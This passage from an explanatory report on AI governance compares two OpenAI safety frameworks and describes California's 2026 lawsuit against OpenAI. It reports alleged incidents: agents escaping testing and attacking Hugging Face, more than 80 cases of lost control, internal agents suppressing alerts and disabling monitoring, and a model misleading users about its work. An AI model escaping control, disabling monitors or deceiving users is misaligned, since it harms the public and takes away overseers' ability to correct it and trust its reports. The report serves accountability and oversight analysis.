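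The same lawyers have a reason to remove the requirement from the next version. A company takes little legal risk by promising less, but it can be fined if it makes an ambitious promise and staff miss a deadline. Comparing OpenAI's two frameworks can test whether this happens. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, before SB 53 became law. In May 2026 it added the Frontier Governance Framework and designated it as the framework that California's law requires the company to follow.

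| Subject | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model at the highest risk level | OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards | No explicit halt; OpenAI may approve continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Outside testers | OpenAI works with them if it thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available | OpenAI "may" ask for their input |
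| Safety Advisory Group | Judges whether models cross thresholds and whether safeguards suffice, then advises leadership | Its recommendations inform the written justification for accepting a risk |
| Unreleased models | Some safeguards, mainly for Critical models and large-scale internal use of models with High cyber capability | Covered "in some cases", for the risk that a model evades oversight |
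| Manipulation and loss of control | Not among the three main dangers | Covered, though much of the approach is exploratory |
| Changes to the framework | Leadership approves them after the advisory group's review | The legal department oversees them; the Safety and Security Committee sees material changes |

Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a watered-down version of the older one. That is fair about the promise to halt, which was the most demanding in the older framework. It is also largely fair about unreleased models, although the 2025 text had big gaps there too. The critics overstate the difference on outside testers, because OpenAI's earlier promise already let the company judge whether a release needed them.

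The newer document does add commitments to draw up a plan to correct any failure to follow the European code, and to decide every six months whether the safety reports on OpenAI's most capable models need updating. It also refers readers to the older one for details of who decides on releases. A court might have to determine whether that reference makes the older rules enforceable.

OpenAI (2026) said it had two documents because the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, while the new one dealt with specific regulatory duties. A company can reasonably want a public legal document that changes less often than its working methods. But the split leaves the explicit duty to halt outside the document that SB 53 directly enforces.

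The timing fits the theory that enforcement discourages promises, but doesn't prove it. *Not For Private Gain* mentions claims that OpenAI broke California's AI safety laws when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and the new framework appeared three months later. OpenAI still did more than the law required, since it later paused training and held back a model. A reviewer mainly loses bargaining power, because if she invokes the halt rule, a manager can now reply that it is company policy and not the law.

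Legal definitions can also narrow what reviewers look for. Severe harms under the new framework include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, the same scale as in SB 53. GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to mislead users about its work would be hard to classify as a severe harm. A review team with ten days may spend all of them on the risks the company must document for regulators.

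The document also can't ensure that the positions it names stay filled. It lists the head of preparedness among the people who may propose changes, but the person in that post had left it by August.

### California against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims. One alleges unfair competition, including misleading statements about safety, and the other that unsafe testing is a public nuisance. Both rely on laws much older than SB 53.

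In the complaint, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI tested models without proper oversight even though it knew they were dangerous, broke its own internal policies, and kept going despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, the state also alleges that OpenAI failed to run the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework. If a court accepts that argument, a lab could be liable for misleading the public with a promise that SB 53 doesn't directly enforce.

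OpenAI has conceded that its reasoning monitors did not run on the evaluations that led to the attack. The legal dispute is more about whether OpenAI had promised to run them and whether its testing was unlawful.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company reported these cases, and IBTimes UK points out that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages.

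The complaint's opening pages quote a warning by current and former staff of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Bonta uses this to show how serious the danger is. Neither of his two claims is for retaliation, so the case is unlikely to settle why OpenAI dismissed its three safety researchers. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that his office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. SB 53 lists the attorney general as one of the recipients for disclosures, so a reviewer at OpenAI who does so may have legal protection that she wouldn't have if she called a reporter.

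The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices and end the alleged nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from unlawful conduct, return money or property obtained through it, and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). A court could reach a far larger sum by counting violations differently, for example by the number of people OpenAI misled. An order could matter more than the money for safety reviewers, because a judge could, for instance, forbid certain tests unless monitoring is running, and a manager could not waive that rule.

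OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general's office. Other labs' models have also broken into outside systems, but that would not by itself answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about its precautions. Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November (Reuters, *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*). No ruling on either claim is known.

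The case could discourage reviewers from putting safety problems in writing. Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Lawyers at other labs may conclude that frank written findings could be used as evidence against them, and advise reviewers to raise such problems by phone. Those calls would leave no record for a board committee or an auditor. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding information, so staying silent carries a legal risk too.
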